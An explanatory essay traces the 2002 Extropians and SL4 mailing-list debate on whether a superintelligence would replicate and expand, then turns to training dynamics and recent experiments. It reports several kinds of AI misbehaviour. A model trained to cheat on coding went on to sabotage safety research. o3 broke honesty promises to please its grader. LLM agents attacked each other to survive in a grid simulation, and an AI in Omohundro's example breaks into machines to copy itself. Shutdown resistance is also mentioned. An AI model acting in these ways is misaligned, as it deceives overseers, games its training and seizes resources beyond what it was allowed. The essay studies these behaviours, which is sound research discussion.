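# Would a self-improving superintelligence copy itself and expand into the universe, or want the opposite?

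## What was the debate about, and what do its terms mean?

Around the year 2000, members of two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over what an artificial mind far more intelligent than any human would do with the universe. Living things spread because they descend from ancestors that left offspring. A mind that engineers built and that then redesigned itself would have no such ancestry, so it was unclear whether it would want to copy itself or colonise space. Some list members expected it to spread anyway, for moral, practical or evolutionary reasons. Others thought it would stay small and dense, avoid founding colonies that might become rivals, or stop once it had what it wanted.

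One of the fullest exchanges began in September 2002 with a photograph of a galaxy called Hoag's Object. The galaxy has a compact ball of stars at its centre, surrounded by a gap that looks almost completely dark and then a ring of young, massive stars. In NASA's caption to the Hubble telescope's picture, Nemiroff and Bonnell (2002) wrote that the galaxy was about 100,000 light years wide and about 600 million light years away. They said nobody knew how it had formed, though astronomers had found similar galaxies and had suggested causes such as an ancient collision.

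Robert Bradbury, who had worked out designs for computers the size of a solar system, posted the picture to the Extropians list under the heading "Engineered Galaxy?" and invited members to judge for themselves. Louis Newstrom (2002), in *Re: ASTRONOMY: Engineered Galaxy?*, judged the galaxy natural, because many galaxies had this shape and the lack of a visible cause for one was no reason to suspect engineers. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, was more playful. In *Re: Ringworld Galaxy* (2002), he said the ring reminded him of his own idea for a giant computer, whose builders would drop some of a galaxy's stars into the core as building material and park the others in high orbits as fuel. Bradbury (2002) offered a similar reading on 8 September. Stars packed into the middle would keep communication delays short, while massive stars, whose radiation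 is bad for delicate computers, could produce useful heavy elements at the edge. Within half an hour he had conceded that the galaxy might not be so unusual.

By then the conversation had moved from astronomy to motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to build superhuman AI safely, found the idea of rearranged stars "kind of anthropomorphic" (Yudkowsky, 2002). He thought a society far beyond the human would either ignore stars or turn them into something else, and probably wouldn't stop halfway. The engineered galaxy he imagined was a very dense clump of computing matter that had already sent out probes. Bradbury wanted to know why anyone would spend good material on seeding distant galaxies. Eugen Leitl, Bradbury's most persistent opponent on the list, thought that only a general halt to spreading needed special explanation.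 Within two days the thread had a new title, "PROCREATION: to what end?".

On 9 September, in *Re: PROCREATION: to what end?*, Yudkowsky (2002) listed six possible states for matter, as an enlightened civilisation might see them, and asked what good reason such a civilisation could have to stay at home. He forwarded the message to SL4 as "Expansion vs. navel-gazing". Samantha Atkins (2002), in *Re: Expansion vs. navel-gazing*, questioned its moral assumptions almost item by item. Emlyn O'Regan, another subscriber, tried to mediate between Leitl and Bradbury. Yudkowsky called the idea of staying at home anthropomorphic, and a day later Bradbury (2002) wondered whether going out to claim resources was itself a habit of thought that humans have because of their limited size.

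### The lists and the earlier rounds

*The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes the Extropians as a group of transhumanist futurists centred in California. Transhumanists hope to use technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits. The group's name comes from "extropy", which *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". In the debate, Bradbury in particular liked to ask which course of action would be more "extropic". SL4 was a smaller list that Yudkowsky founded to discuss the Singularity, the predicted point at which minds smarter than humans begin to drive technical progress. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how startling future technologies are.

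None of this was new to the regulars. "We are back into the same old discussions again," Bradbury sighed on 8 September, and Leitl agreed. The archive holds at least these earlier rounds:

- **July 1998.** Robin Hanson, in *Re: The Singularity*, an economist, proposed to predict the motives of future minds from natural selection and from what they would carry over from present creatures. In the same thread Dan Clemmensen (1998) saw no reasonable way to defend any particular prediction about what a superintelligence would choose.
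- **January 2000.** Yudkowsky asked why, if superintelligences were so hungry, the first species to produce one had not eaten the universe. Bradbury (2000) passed on an answer from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, that moral minds would leave alone anything rich in information. Leitl (2000) replied that less moral ones would turn up too, "the cosmic equivalent of crabgrass".
- **July 2000.** Bradbury (2000), in *Re: ...The evolution of Stellar Based Superminds...*, held that settling another star costs more than it brings and exiles the settler from the economy at home.
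- **August 2001.** Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Speculations about aliens*, suggested that a mind in command of a whole solar system might forbid interstellar colonisation.
- **November 2001.** Bradbury argued that colonies were likely to become competitors. The point was new to Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: correction Fermi 2*, who doubted it but wrote out a list of what would have to be true for it to hold.

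The 2002 thread did not settle the matter either. In July 2003, Hanson was still objecting, in *Re: Evolution*, that Bradbury had projected his own desires onto all advanced life.

### Minds, machines and the silent sky

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, had defined superintelligence for the Extropians list in August 1998. *FAQ: superintelligence* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. Bostrom separated a weak form, a human-like mind that runs faster, from a strong form that thinks in better ways. A mind can run faster without thinking in better ways, as a dog's brain would if it ran at a thousand times its normal speed.

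A seed AI is one possible route to such a mind. Its builders make an AI that can improve its own design, and each improved version is better at designing the next, until the result is a superintelligence. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky credits the thesis of an "intelligence explosion" to the statistician I. J. Good. The route matters because a seed AI's goals would depend on what its makers gave it and what survived the rewriting. Transhumanists also hoped to become superintelligent themselves, by adding to their brains or copying their minds into computers, and people who did that could keep their human drives. List members often moved between these two cases. Yudkowsky's message of 9 September concerns a whole civilisation with citizens, and Bradbury at one point worried that fellow list members might clone a million copies of themselves and build interstellar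 arks.

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Bradbury proposed using it to build a Matrioshka brain, a design that *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) named after Russian nesting dolls. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) describes the structure as a set of concentric Dyson spheres, each a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and takes in its light. The innermost shell computes with starlight and gives off waste heat. The next shell runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outward until little usable energy is left. At the limit, with an outer shell as cold as the faint background glow of the universe, the machine would be several light years across, according to figures Bradbury gave the list, and would need more material than one solar system holds. A Jupiter brain is a smaller computer, about the size of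 a giant planet.

In this debate, a probe is a small craft that builds an industrial base or a mind from local material on arrival. Writers often call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could build copies of itself. Leitl (2002) described the first one to reach a star as a "bootstrap", which would build the equipment to slow later arrivals down efficiently or, if they travel as data in a beam, to receive them. *What Is Transhumanism?*, an essay on Bostrom's website, notes that once a colony can launch its own probes, the growth is exponential and needs nothing further from Earth. If every new colony founded two more, the thirty-seventh round alone would produce about 137 billion colonies, more than one for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion.

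That arithmetic gives the Fermi question its force. The question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why we see no sign of other civilisations although they have had time to spread. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* reasons from the history of life on Earth that some of our descendants will try to colonise the planets, then the stars, then other galaxies. By the same reasoning, civilisations elsewhere should have done so too. In *Re: Possible solution to Fermi's Paradox?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked why superintelligences, if they have any goals in this universe, do not extend their influence at the speed of light. He could find no set of assumptions that led to the silence. Bradbury, in a message that Yudkowsky (1999) quoted that September, saw four possibilities: technological life rarely arises; superintelligences settle into benevolence, caretaking, indifference or quiescence; we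 live at an unusually early moment; or the path to superintelligence always kills those who take it. Claims about what superintelligences want therefore also implied what astronomers should see, assuming that astronomers would recognise the works of such minds.

### Copies, offspring and territory

The participants used "reproduce", "replicate", "colonise" and "expand" more or less interchangeably, which caused some of their disagreements. Replicating means making copies of oneself that keep the same goals. Reproducing means making offspring that may have goals of their own. Expanding means taking control of more matter and energy over a larger region, with or without making copies or offspring.

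A mind that starts an identical copy of itself on hardware it already owns, as a safeguard against accidents, has replicated but has not reproduced or expanded into new territory. If it gave half of that hardware to a new mind and let that mind work out its own aims, it would have reproduced, still without expanding.

The thread itself contains an example of expansion without reproduction. O'Regan had argued that a civilisation that wanted to stop the replicators would have to take over all the matter first, and so would have to replicate too. Bradbury replied that it could send machines to occupy unclaimed star systems, and that these would need only enough intelligence to destroy incoming seeds from strangers. The matter would stay where it was until the owner came close enough to use it. "But then you aren't creating 'offspring' that represent future competitors," he wrote. Yudkowsky gave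 a simpler case, remarking that even a mind with no wish to reproduce would still want to grow.

In practice these activities can overlap. Leitl's interstellar seeds both expand and reproduce. Leitl (2002) wrote that the seeds must be autonomous and that each would carry only a "pickled agenda", which the seedling would carry out as it saw fit. Bradbury (2001) described a copy that slowly turns into offspring. A superintelligence drifts close to an untouched solar system, sends over a swarm of construction robots and clones itself there. The two minds start with the same goals, but as the systems move apart, each mind accumulates new thoughts faster than it can practically transmit them. When the two next meet, perhaps a few billion years later, they are unlikely to recognise each other.

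Two more terms describe why a mind would do any of these things. A terminal goal is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something wanted because it helps achieve another goal. For example, someone who wants a train ticket only so she can visit her sister no longer needs it if her sister turns up at the door. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane applies the distinction to extraterrestrials and argues that, whatever their terminal goals, they would share the instrumental goals of preserving themselves and acquiring resources.

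The list members of 2002 lacked these labels but were close to the idea. Leitl argued that reason alone cannot show that living is better than dying, and that this requires an axiom from outside. Sandberg (2002) answered with a point from the novelist Ayn Rand, that once you have chosen existence, for whatever reason, a great deal follows. O'Regan (2002) objected that the same could be said of reproduction, so the argument gave no reason to choose one over the other. They were asking, in effect, what can serve as a terminal goal. Bradbury was also looking for one when he asked why anyone free of sex hormones would want to colonise galaxies. Two of the reasons O'Regan went on to list, defence and backup copies, are instrumental, so a mind that did not value spreading for its own sake could act on either.

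### What the opposite of spreading can mean

Bradbury and those who leaned his way had several different things in mind when they doubted that a superintelligence would spread.

One was inward concentration, which means becoming smaller, denser and faster instead of spreading out. In January 2000 a list member, Gary Tripp, imagined civilisations that convert their own planet into one immensely powerful computer and move inside. Leitl (2000), in *Re: \*Bzzzt\* Fermi Paradox*, quoted Tripp and disagreed with him. Bradbury wrote in 2002, "One wants to get smaller not bigger." Density does not rule out colonies, however. The engineered galaxy in Yudkowsky's first reply was a dense clump that had also launched probes.

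Refusing to found colonies is a separate decision, and it has more to do with avoiding rival minds than with limiting size. A superintelligence might refuse to create any distant mind that could later compete with it, but still hold a lot of territory through simple machines of the kind Bradbury described. The refusal can also lead a superintelligence to concentrate itself. In November 2001 Yudkowsky reasoned that if long signal delays turned the parts of any mind against each other, every superintelligence would have a strong reason to pack itself into the densest computing space it could make.

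A mind might also stop expanding because it is satisfied. In January 1999 a poster called Samael, quoted in *Re: Big Bang demiurges* (Yudkowsky, 1999), asked whether other civilisations would bother to fill the galaxy when they could make their home planet more habitable and improve the quality of life there. The "quiescence" on Bradbury's 1999 list is a similar idea. A satisfied mind need not fear rivals or care about density, and it might occupy a planet or a galaxy when it stops, depending on what it took to satisfy it.

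## Would a designed mind inherit the drive to reproduce?

Living things have their wants because of natural selection. Selection requires that individuals differ in ways their offspring inherit, and that some of these differences affect how many offspring survive. Suppose one animal in a hundred is unusually attentive to its young, its offspring share the tendency, and attentive parents raise 5 percent more young than the rest. The ratio of attentive to inattentive animals then grows by 5 percent each generation. Half the population is attentive after about 94 generations and 99 percent after about 188, whether or not any animal knows this is happening.

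Fear of predators, sexual desire and the distress a parent feels when an infant cries presumably spread in this way. Each of these drives raised an animal's fitness, meaning its success at leaving descendants, but none of them contains any notion of fitness. A mouse that freezes at the smell of a cat isn't thinking about its descendants. The drives are far older than any animal that could. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, described human reasoning as a late layer on top of many features that had evolved to work without it. Some of those features look useless. For instance, people in unending pain can go mad, which does nothing for their fitness. Yudkowsky guessed that ancestors who were hurt that badly mostly died soon anyway, so whether they stayed sane had little effect on how many descendants they left.

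Couples who use contraception satisfy a desire that evolved because it led to descendants, but they avoid having the descendants. They may know why the desire evolved, but knowing it doesn't make them want as many descendants as possible. Few men who learn about evolution, for example, start donating sperm as often as they can. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't make a product of selection pursue fitness, and a mind that engineers built, with no ancestors, would seem to have even less reason to pursue it.

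### Bradbury's hormone argument

Bradbury made roughly this point on 8 September 2002, in a passage that Leitl quoted in his reply. He complained that Leitl had never explained why any rational individual free of sex hormones would want to launch seeds to other stars. He added that it seemed like a lot of work even for someone with those hormones.

He based this on people around him. He believed that the whole board of the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the Extropians, was childless, and so were six of the seven siblings and cousins in his branch of the Bradbury family. He guessed that a survey of the list would show that much of the drive to procreate had been redirected into other things. He thought longer lives would weaken the drive further, as in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Against the Fall of Night*.

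However, everyone in this sample had sex hormones. Like contraception, the count shows that people who have the drive to reproduce can go without having children, but it is little evidence about a mind that never had the drive. Redirection doesn't obviously support Bradbury's argument either, since people could redirect the drive into building starships.

Some of the childless were also just postponing having children. Harvey Newstrom, another subscriber, replied that control over their own reproduction was one of the things that set transhumanists apart from earlier humans. Brian Phillips supported this but said some of them were waiting for cloning and better genetic enhancement. Phillips, who was not yet forty, also wanted an income in the high five figures before having children. For people who hope to live for centuries, having no children at that age is weak evidence about how many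 they will eventually have.

Leitl accepted that geeks were not "breeding furiously", but wrote that "we're weird" and "we're not running this place". Birth rates differ between groups, and he expected whatever makes people breed to win in the long run, while a style of reasoning that stops them would die out. Bradbury therefore needed a mechanism that would make the whole world stop breeding, suddenly and permanently. Bradbury objected that Leitl's plans suited only an emotional, irrational civilisation. Leitl replied that even Spock, the logical alien in *Star Trek*, had a mating season, and that we live in an "emotionally driven, irrational reality".

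Leitl's reply is about which minds will become common if many minds reproduce at different rates. It doesn't show what any one of them would want, and it doesn't apply to a single seed AI that has no competitors and makes no offspring.

### Selfishness as an evolved trait

The list already had a more careful version of Bradbury's argument. In April 2001, Yudkowsky had announced a first draft of *Creating Friendly AI* there, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The draft's table of contents included the heading "Selfishness is an evolved trait". The full version followed in June.

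Yudkowsky's main example is retaliation. A human who is punched on the nose feels an urge to hit back, which depends on complicated mental machinery that natural selection assembled over many generations. Yudkowsky argued that this machinery would not appear in a young AI's source code unless somebody put it there. If the AI were punched, it might still work out that hitting back would serve one of its goals, such as reducing traffic, but it would hit back only when doing so helped.

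Yudkowsky complained that people kept granting this point and then arguing that an AI would surely give itself an instinct to hit back anyway, because an instinct is more efficient than working things out each time. He replied that brains need instincts because neurons are slow, firing at most about 200 times a second. A brain compensates by running enormous numbers of them in parallel, but it has time for only a few steps in a row before it must act, so it needs reactions that are ready in advance. A processor running at two billion cycles a second can work out afresh whether to hit back, using perhaps 0.01 percent to 1 percent of the time the response takes. An instinct would save the AI that time but would also fire when hitting back damages its goals, so the AI would be worse off by the standard of the goals it has now.

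The same reasoning applies to offspring. An AI might copy itself whenever that served its goals, and stop when it no longer did, without ever developing a lasting desire for descendants. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish how often copies or territory would be useful.

He extended the argument from particular instincts to the self. In his picture, human goals have the same structure from person to person, with a variable "I" that each individual replaces with their own name. They took this form because selection worked mainly on individuals. A designed mind could have a detailed model of its own hardware and still give its own welfare no special place among the things it cares about. He suggested that such an AI, if asked about its own welfare, would answer, "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but be no more inclined to favor itself.

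He noted that many readers found this hard to accept because they imagined a selfish creature suppressing its selfishness, and expected the suppression to fail once the creature could rewrite itself. In his view there is nothing to suppress, because a goal system centred on its owner has to be added to a mind. He also argued against the idea that self-concern arises automatically in anything that can represent itself. If it did, a goal system should come to value the goal system. Humans value the whole human, which is the unit that reproduces, as one would expect if natural selection had produced the concern.

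This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that every intelligent being must want offspring. But it also raises a problem for Bradbury, whose superintelligences stay at home partly because they fear that colonies might one day threaten them. A mind without self-centred goals would have this fear only if it cared about something other than itself that the colonies could damage.

### Is staying alive any more rational?

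Bradbury never applied his argument to survival. On 9 September he wrote that he had yet to see a rational argument for propagation over self-preservation, as though self-preservation needed no justification. Leitl replied that survival, too, needs an axiom from outside reason. He allowed that one could write the axiom into the definition of rationality, but said that would be arbitrary. He added that he wasn't adamant about his own survival either.

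This reply seems correct. Bradbury removed the hormones from his imagined mind but left the fear of death, although selection produced both. If we remove everything selection produced, the mind has no more reason to guard itself at home for a billion years than to launch ships.

Sandberg tried to strengthen the case for valuing survival. He wrote that all living beings have ancestors that treated life as better than non-life, so "we are for life because we are alive". He compared this to the anthropic principle, the observation that we can only find ourselves in conditions that allow observers. This explains well why living things cling to life, but O'Regan objected that the same argument applies to reproduction. That objection could, if anything, go further. All our ancestors reproduced, and nearly all of them are dead, so if descent determined what we should value, we should value offspring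 over survival. O'Regan thought transhumanists ought to question both imperatives, because how things are bears no relation to how they should be for a given individual or group.

Sandberg's idea leads to a different conclusion for machines. A seed AI has no ancestors that chose life. It exists because people wanted something from it, and they will presumably keep and copy the versions that provide it. If existing things tend to favour whatever brought them into existence, an AI should favour being useful to its makers.

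### What training selects

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that programmers write an AI's goals into its code. He was aware of other methods, as the contents list he posted in April 2001 has a part on "Directed evolution in goal systems" that ends with the heading "Conclusion: Evolution is not safe".

Today's AI companies use a method between the two. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and change these step by step until the network is good at predicting human writing. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and each update makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Nobody writes the resulting motives, which could come from the people whose writing the model learned to predict, or could be new ones that the scoring favoured.

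The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler thinks people expect the wrong things from AI development because every intelligence they have known evolved. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives; what survives determines what exists". Evolution tests whole organisms, and one that fails to keep itself going contributes nothing to the future, so self-preservation comes before everything else. Developers select parameters, network designs, training methods and data for performance on the tasks they care about, not for whether a particular system persists.

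Drexler finds other differences between AI development and biological evolution. In training, even a bad intermediate version provides information about how to adjust the parameters, whereas an animal that dies only drops out of the population. Research teams copy each other's inventions, but bats cannot copy birds' wings. It is often unclear what "self" an AI system would preserve, since one application may briefly call up dozens of models and then discard them. Drexler concludes that such systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply intelligence when someone gives them a task and have no underlying project of their own. He compares them to domestic animals, which breeders selected for usefulness and good temper even where this made the animals less fit for the wild. Modern dairy cows, for example, need people to look after them.

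The comparison with livestock is good, but it supports Drexler less than he suggests. Domesticated cattle still eat, mate and defend their calves, because breeders began with wild animals and changed only some of their traits. A language model similarly begins with human writing, which is full of people who want to live, have children and take land. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel" and grants that it can lead to troublesome human-like behaviour, but he maintains that learned patterns depend on context and are easier to modify than the drives around which evolution built every organism. He also lists reinforcement learning, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure as ways a system could come to act on goals or preserve itself. His claim is about what happens by default, and he agrees that people could deliberately build an AI with organism-like drives.

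Researchers disagree about how much of the human material survives training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the finished assistant as "still an enacted human-like persona" that later training has only tailored. It reports that when researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic attributes this to the model inferring what sort of person cheats at coding and taking on the rest of that person's character. If so, training one human motive into a model may also give it others that nobody trained into it. But heavy reinforcement rewards whatever scores well, including strategies that no human-like character would use, so it may gradually pull a model away from any persona.

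Some researchers now study this with the mathematics of evolution. In the standard biological model, if a share p of a population has a trait that gives an advantage s, the share grows at the rate dp/dt = p(1 − p)s. Growth is slow when the trait is rare, fastest when half the population has it, and slow again when nearly all do. For a model in training, p is the share of its attempts that show a given behaviour, and s is the extra reward that the behaviour earns. The essay *Physics of RL* builds a toy model along these lines and describes its equations as similar to this one, with a few additional parts.

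The idea has had some success with real training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how the behaviour of a model called Beam would change during reinforcement learning. According to the report, the model's behaviour before that stage was informative, but how common a behaviour was could change dramatically afterwards. Predictions improved when the developers combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its selective advantage under the scoring rule. They also derived an equation for the reward itself, dR/dt = κησ, where σ is the spread in reward among a group of attempts at the same task and κη is a single constant that describes the training method's learning speed. Reward therefore climbs until the attempts stop differing in quality. This closely resembles a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, which ties the rate at which selection raises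 fitness to the remaining genetic variation in fitness. The developers fitted the constant on one run, and across 318 runs the predicted gains correlated with the actual ones at 0.79.

Training can both copy human motives and select for new ones. Human writing sets how often a model initially shows a behaviour, and the scoring rule used in training then makes that behaviour more or less common. A tendency to make copies of oneself or seize territory would become more common only if it were already present at some frequency and earned extra reward. Most training tasks, such as answering questions and writing code, offer no obvious reward for it. But if agents did better on some task by starting more copies of themselves, training on that task would favour agents that did so.

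Thinking about the grader helps an AI on nearly every task. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which an AI approaches each attempt either by reasoning about how to get reward or by simply doing the task with some local method. Each approach improves with use, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. On a single task, the local method can easily win. As the number of different tasks grows, reasoning about reward gains more from this transfer, and with enough variety it becomes dominant even if it was very rare at first. The result depends on assumptions that the essay calls strong and unrealistic, such as that thinking about reward brings better scores on average, and that skill at a task doesn't help an AI that is also thinking about reward.

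In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. It similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

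*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the task. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They took versions of o3 from different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies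 a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A broader test used trivial coding-style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark a grader or a user preferred. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions again favored the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

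*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect from reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would fit the toy model, but other differences between the two systems could also explain the result.

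The o3 result weakens one premise of *Creating Friendly AI*, because researchers found a complicated motive, or something that functions like one, that nobody had written into the system. Evolution rarely produces this kind of motive. A reward-seeking model represents what training selects for, as a mouse would if it planned its day around its number of grandchildren. But seeking a good score is not a wish for offspring, whether the model seeks it as a terminal goal or as an instrumental one, for instance to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish the two.

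### Agents that could breed and starve

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, of the University of Tokyo and the company Alternative Machine, tested reproduction directly in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They put language models in charge of simple creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. They adapted the set-up from Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s simulation in which creatures with fixed rules compete for food.

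Each creature had a store of energy. Moving used 2 units a turn, staying put used 1, and reaching a food source added 50. A creature that ran out of energy died and left the simulation. Reproducing used 150 units. Creatures could see nearby squares, send messages, give energy to neighbours, or kill them and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but set no goal. Across the experiments, the two researchers used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By late 2026, much more capable models had overtaken all eight.

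In the experiment on reproduction, food was plentiful and the creatures could neither attack nor share. The population grew exponentially over 200 turns, with very few deaths. Most creatures reproduced soon after they had enough energy to, though a substantial minority stored much more first. Masumori and Ikegami took this to suggest "intrinsic reproductive drives". They also found that the mean and variance of the energy at which creatures reproduced followed Taylor's law, a relation also seen in animal populations.

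The experiment used only GPT-4o-mini, because larger populations of better models would have cost too much to run. Random choice is also a simpler explanation for the model's behavior. The reply form in the paper's appendix offers six actions: four directions, staying put, and "reproduce". A creature that picked among them at random would reproduce, on average, within about six turns of being able to, and with enough food its population would also grow exponentially. The researchers compared the creatures' movements with a random walk, but they report no such comparison for reproduction. Taylor's law is weak evidence here, since it also holds in many non-biological systems.

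The instructions also encouraged a biological interpretation. They described the creatures as able to "die", and the status report each turn listed a creature's parent, its descendants and how many steps it had survived. One creature in the appendix wrote of maintaining "colony viability" and keeping its options open for reproduction. It chose to stay where it was instead of reproducing, although it had 343 units of energy, more than twice the energy needed to produce an offspring, and the population was well below that experiment's limit of 60.

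That limit came from a longer experiment, of 1,000 turns, in which the creatures could also share and attack. Creatures run by GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce and shared little. Once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they settled in the rich areas and moved little. Creatures run by GPT-4o kept exploring, although they also had enough energy. The experiment was very small, but both groups lived under the same rules, and neither a general law that intelligent agents keep spreading nor one that they stop when satisfied would account for both results.

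The survival test gave more dramatic results. Masumori and Ikegami placed two creatures side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and the two Gemini models attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3 percent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate did not change.

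The reported percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o went from attacking in five trials to attacking in one. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 percent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami thought the drop suggested that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since the model behaved differently when the scenario was presented as only a game. But nothing was at stake for the model in either version, and both described a world of coordinates and energy points. It seems at least as likely that the added sentence changed which familiar story the model was continuing. Without that sentence, the prompt resembled a survival tale about two starving strangers with one meal between them, and in many such tales somebody attacks.

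In another test, the researchers told the creatures to go north and fetch a treasure within 20 steps. On a safe path, every model except GPT-4o-mini did so reliably. When the path led through poison, with a warning that anyone who stepped on it would soon die, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. A drive to survive would explain the refusals, but so would practical sense, since a creature that expects to die on the way is unlikely to bring back the treasure. If the models had picked up a survival drive from human writing, a one-line instruction was enough to override it in three of the more capable ones.

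Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which they describe as full of survival reasoning that evolution refined. They leave open whether the models form genuine goals or do sophisticated pattern matching. They also mention reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, though critics attribute those results to unclear instructions.

The right test should distinguish a drive from an imitation of one. A drive ought to persist in situations that look nothing like a familiar story, and when acting on it leaves the agent worse off in other ways. The researchers tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and got similar results, but all three phrases fit the same story. A stricter test would remove all mention of birth, death and attack and give the actions meaningless labels, while keeping the same gains and losses. The method that Højmark and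 colleagues used on o3 could also help, since it changes what a model believes without telling the model it is being tested, and they suggest using it on dispositions other than reward-seeking.

An AI that merely imitates the conquerors it has read about would still take unclaimed planets whenever it had the rockets to reach them. A seed AI, however, could also examine the habits its training had left in it and decide which to keep. By Yudkowsky's reasoning about retaliation, it would drop an urge to multiply if it saw the urge as a crude shortcut to something else it wanted. But if training had made having descendants one of its ultimate goals, the same reasoning implies that it would keep the goal, because a version of itself that no longer wanted descendants would have fewer of them.

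## Would almost any goal give a superintelligence a reason to expand?

A seed AI that deleted its own urge to multiply might still launch probes into space. If more matter and energy would help it achieve its other goals, it has an instrumental reason to take control of more of them, even if it inherited no desire for territory. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different terminal goals will share many instrumental goals.

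### The chess robot

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) started his argument from wasted effort. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. Omohundro calls flaws like this vulnerabilities. Evolution removes only the ones that animals run into. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and came back to fight it every day for a month. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself can find and repair its vulnerabilities before it runs into them.

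Theorems that began with von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern show that an agent with no vulnerabilities left after the repairs acts as if it gave every possible future a number, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is.

Omohundro's other main premise comes from physics. Everything an agent might do, whether proving theorems or bringing about world peace, takes space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, so an agent with almost any goal will try to acquire them. It will also try to use them efficiently and to stay in existence. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, by analogy with human ones. Most matter and energy lies beyond Earth, so a programmer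 building a chess machine may find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", especially if the machine plans far ahead.

It may also want to copy itself. Omohundro told an AI conference in Memphis in March 2008 that a carelessly designed chess robot would break into other machines and make copies of itself, according to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He had set out the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) and later summarized it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and copies of you would let you play more of it, you should try to make copies.

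How much a superintelligence would replicate depends on its exact goal. If a chess-playing robot wants as much good chess in the world as possible, its copies' games count as much as its own. If it wants to play one perfect game, copies are useful only as extra computing power. If it counts only the games it wins itself, it might want copies mainly as opponents that resign early, so that it can win more games. More matter and energy would help in all of these cases, so the argument supports expansion more strongly than replication.

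The premise about vulnerabilities is the weaker of the two. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with slightly incoherent beliefs loses money only if it meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. An agent that expects no such bookmakers, or never bets, might reasonably leave its beliefs as they are. But an argument for expansion doesn't need a perfectly coherent agent, since even a fairly incoherent one could recognize that a second star's resources would be useful.

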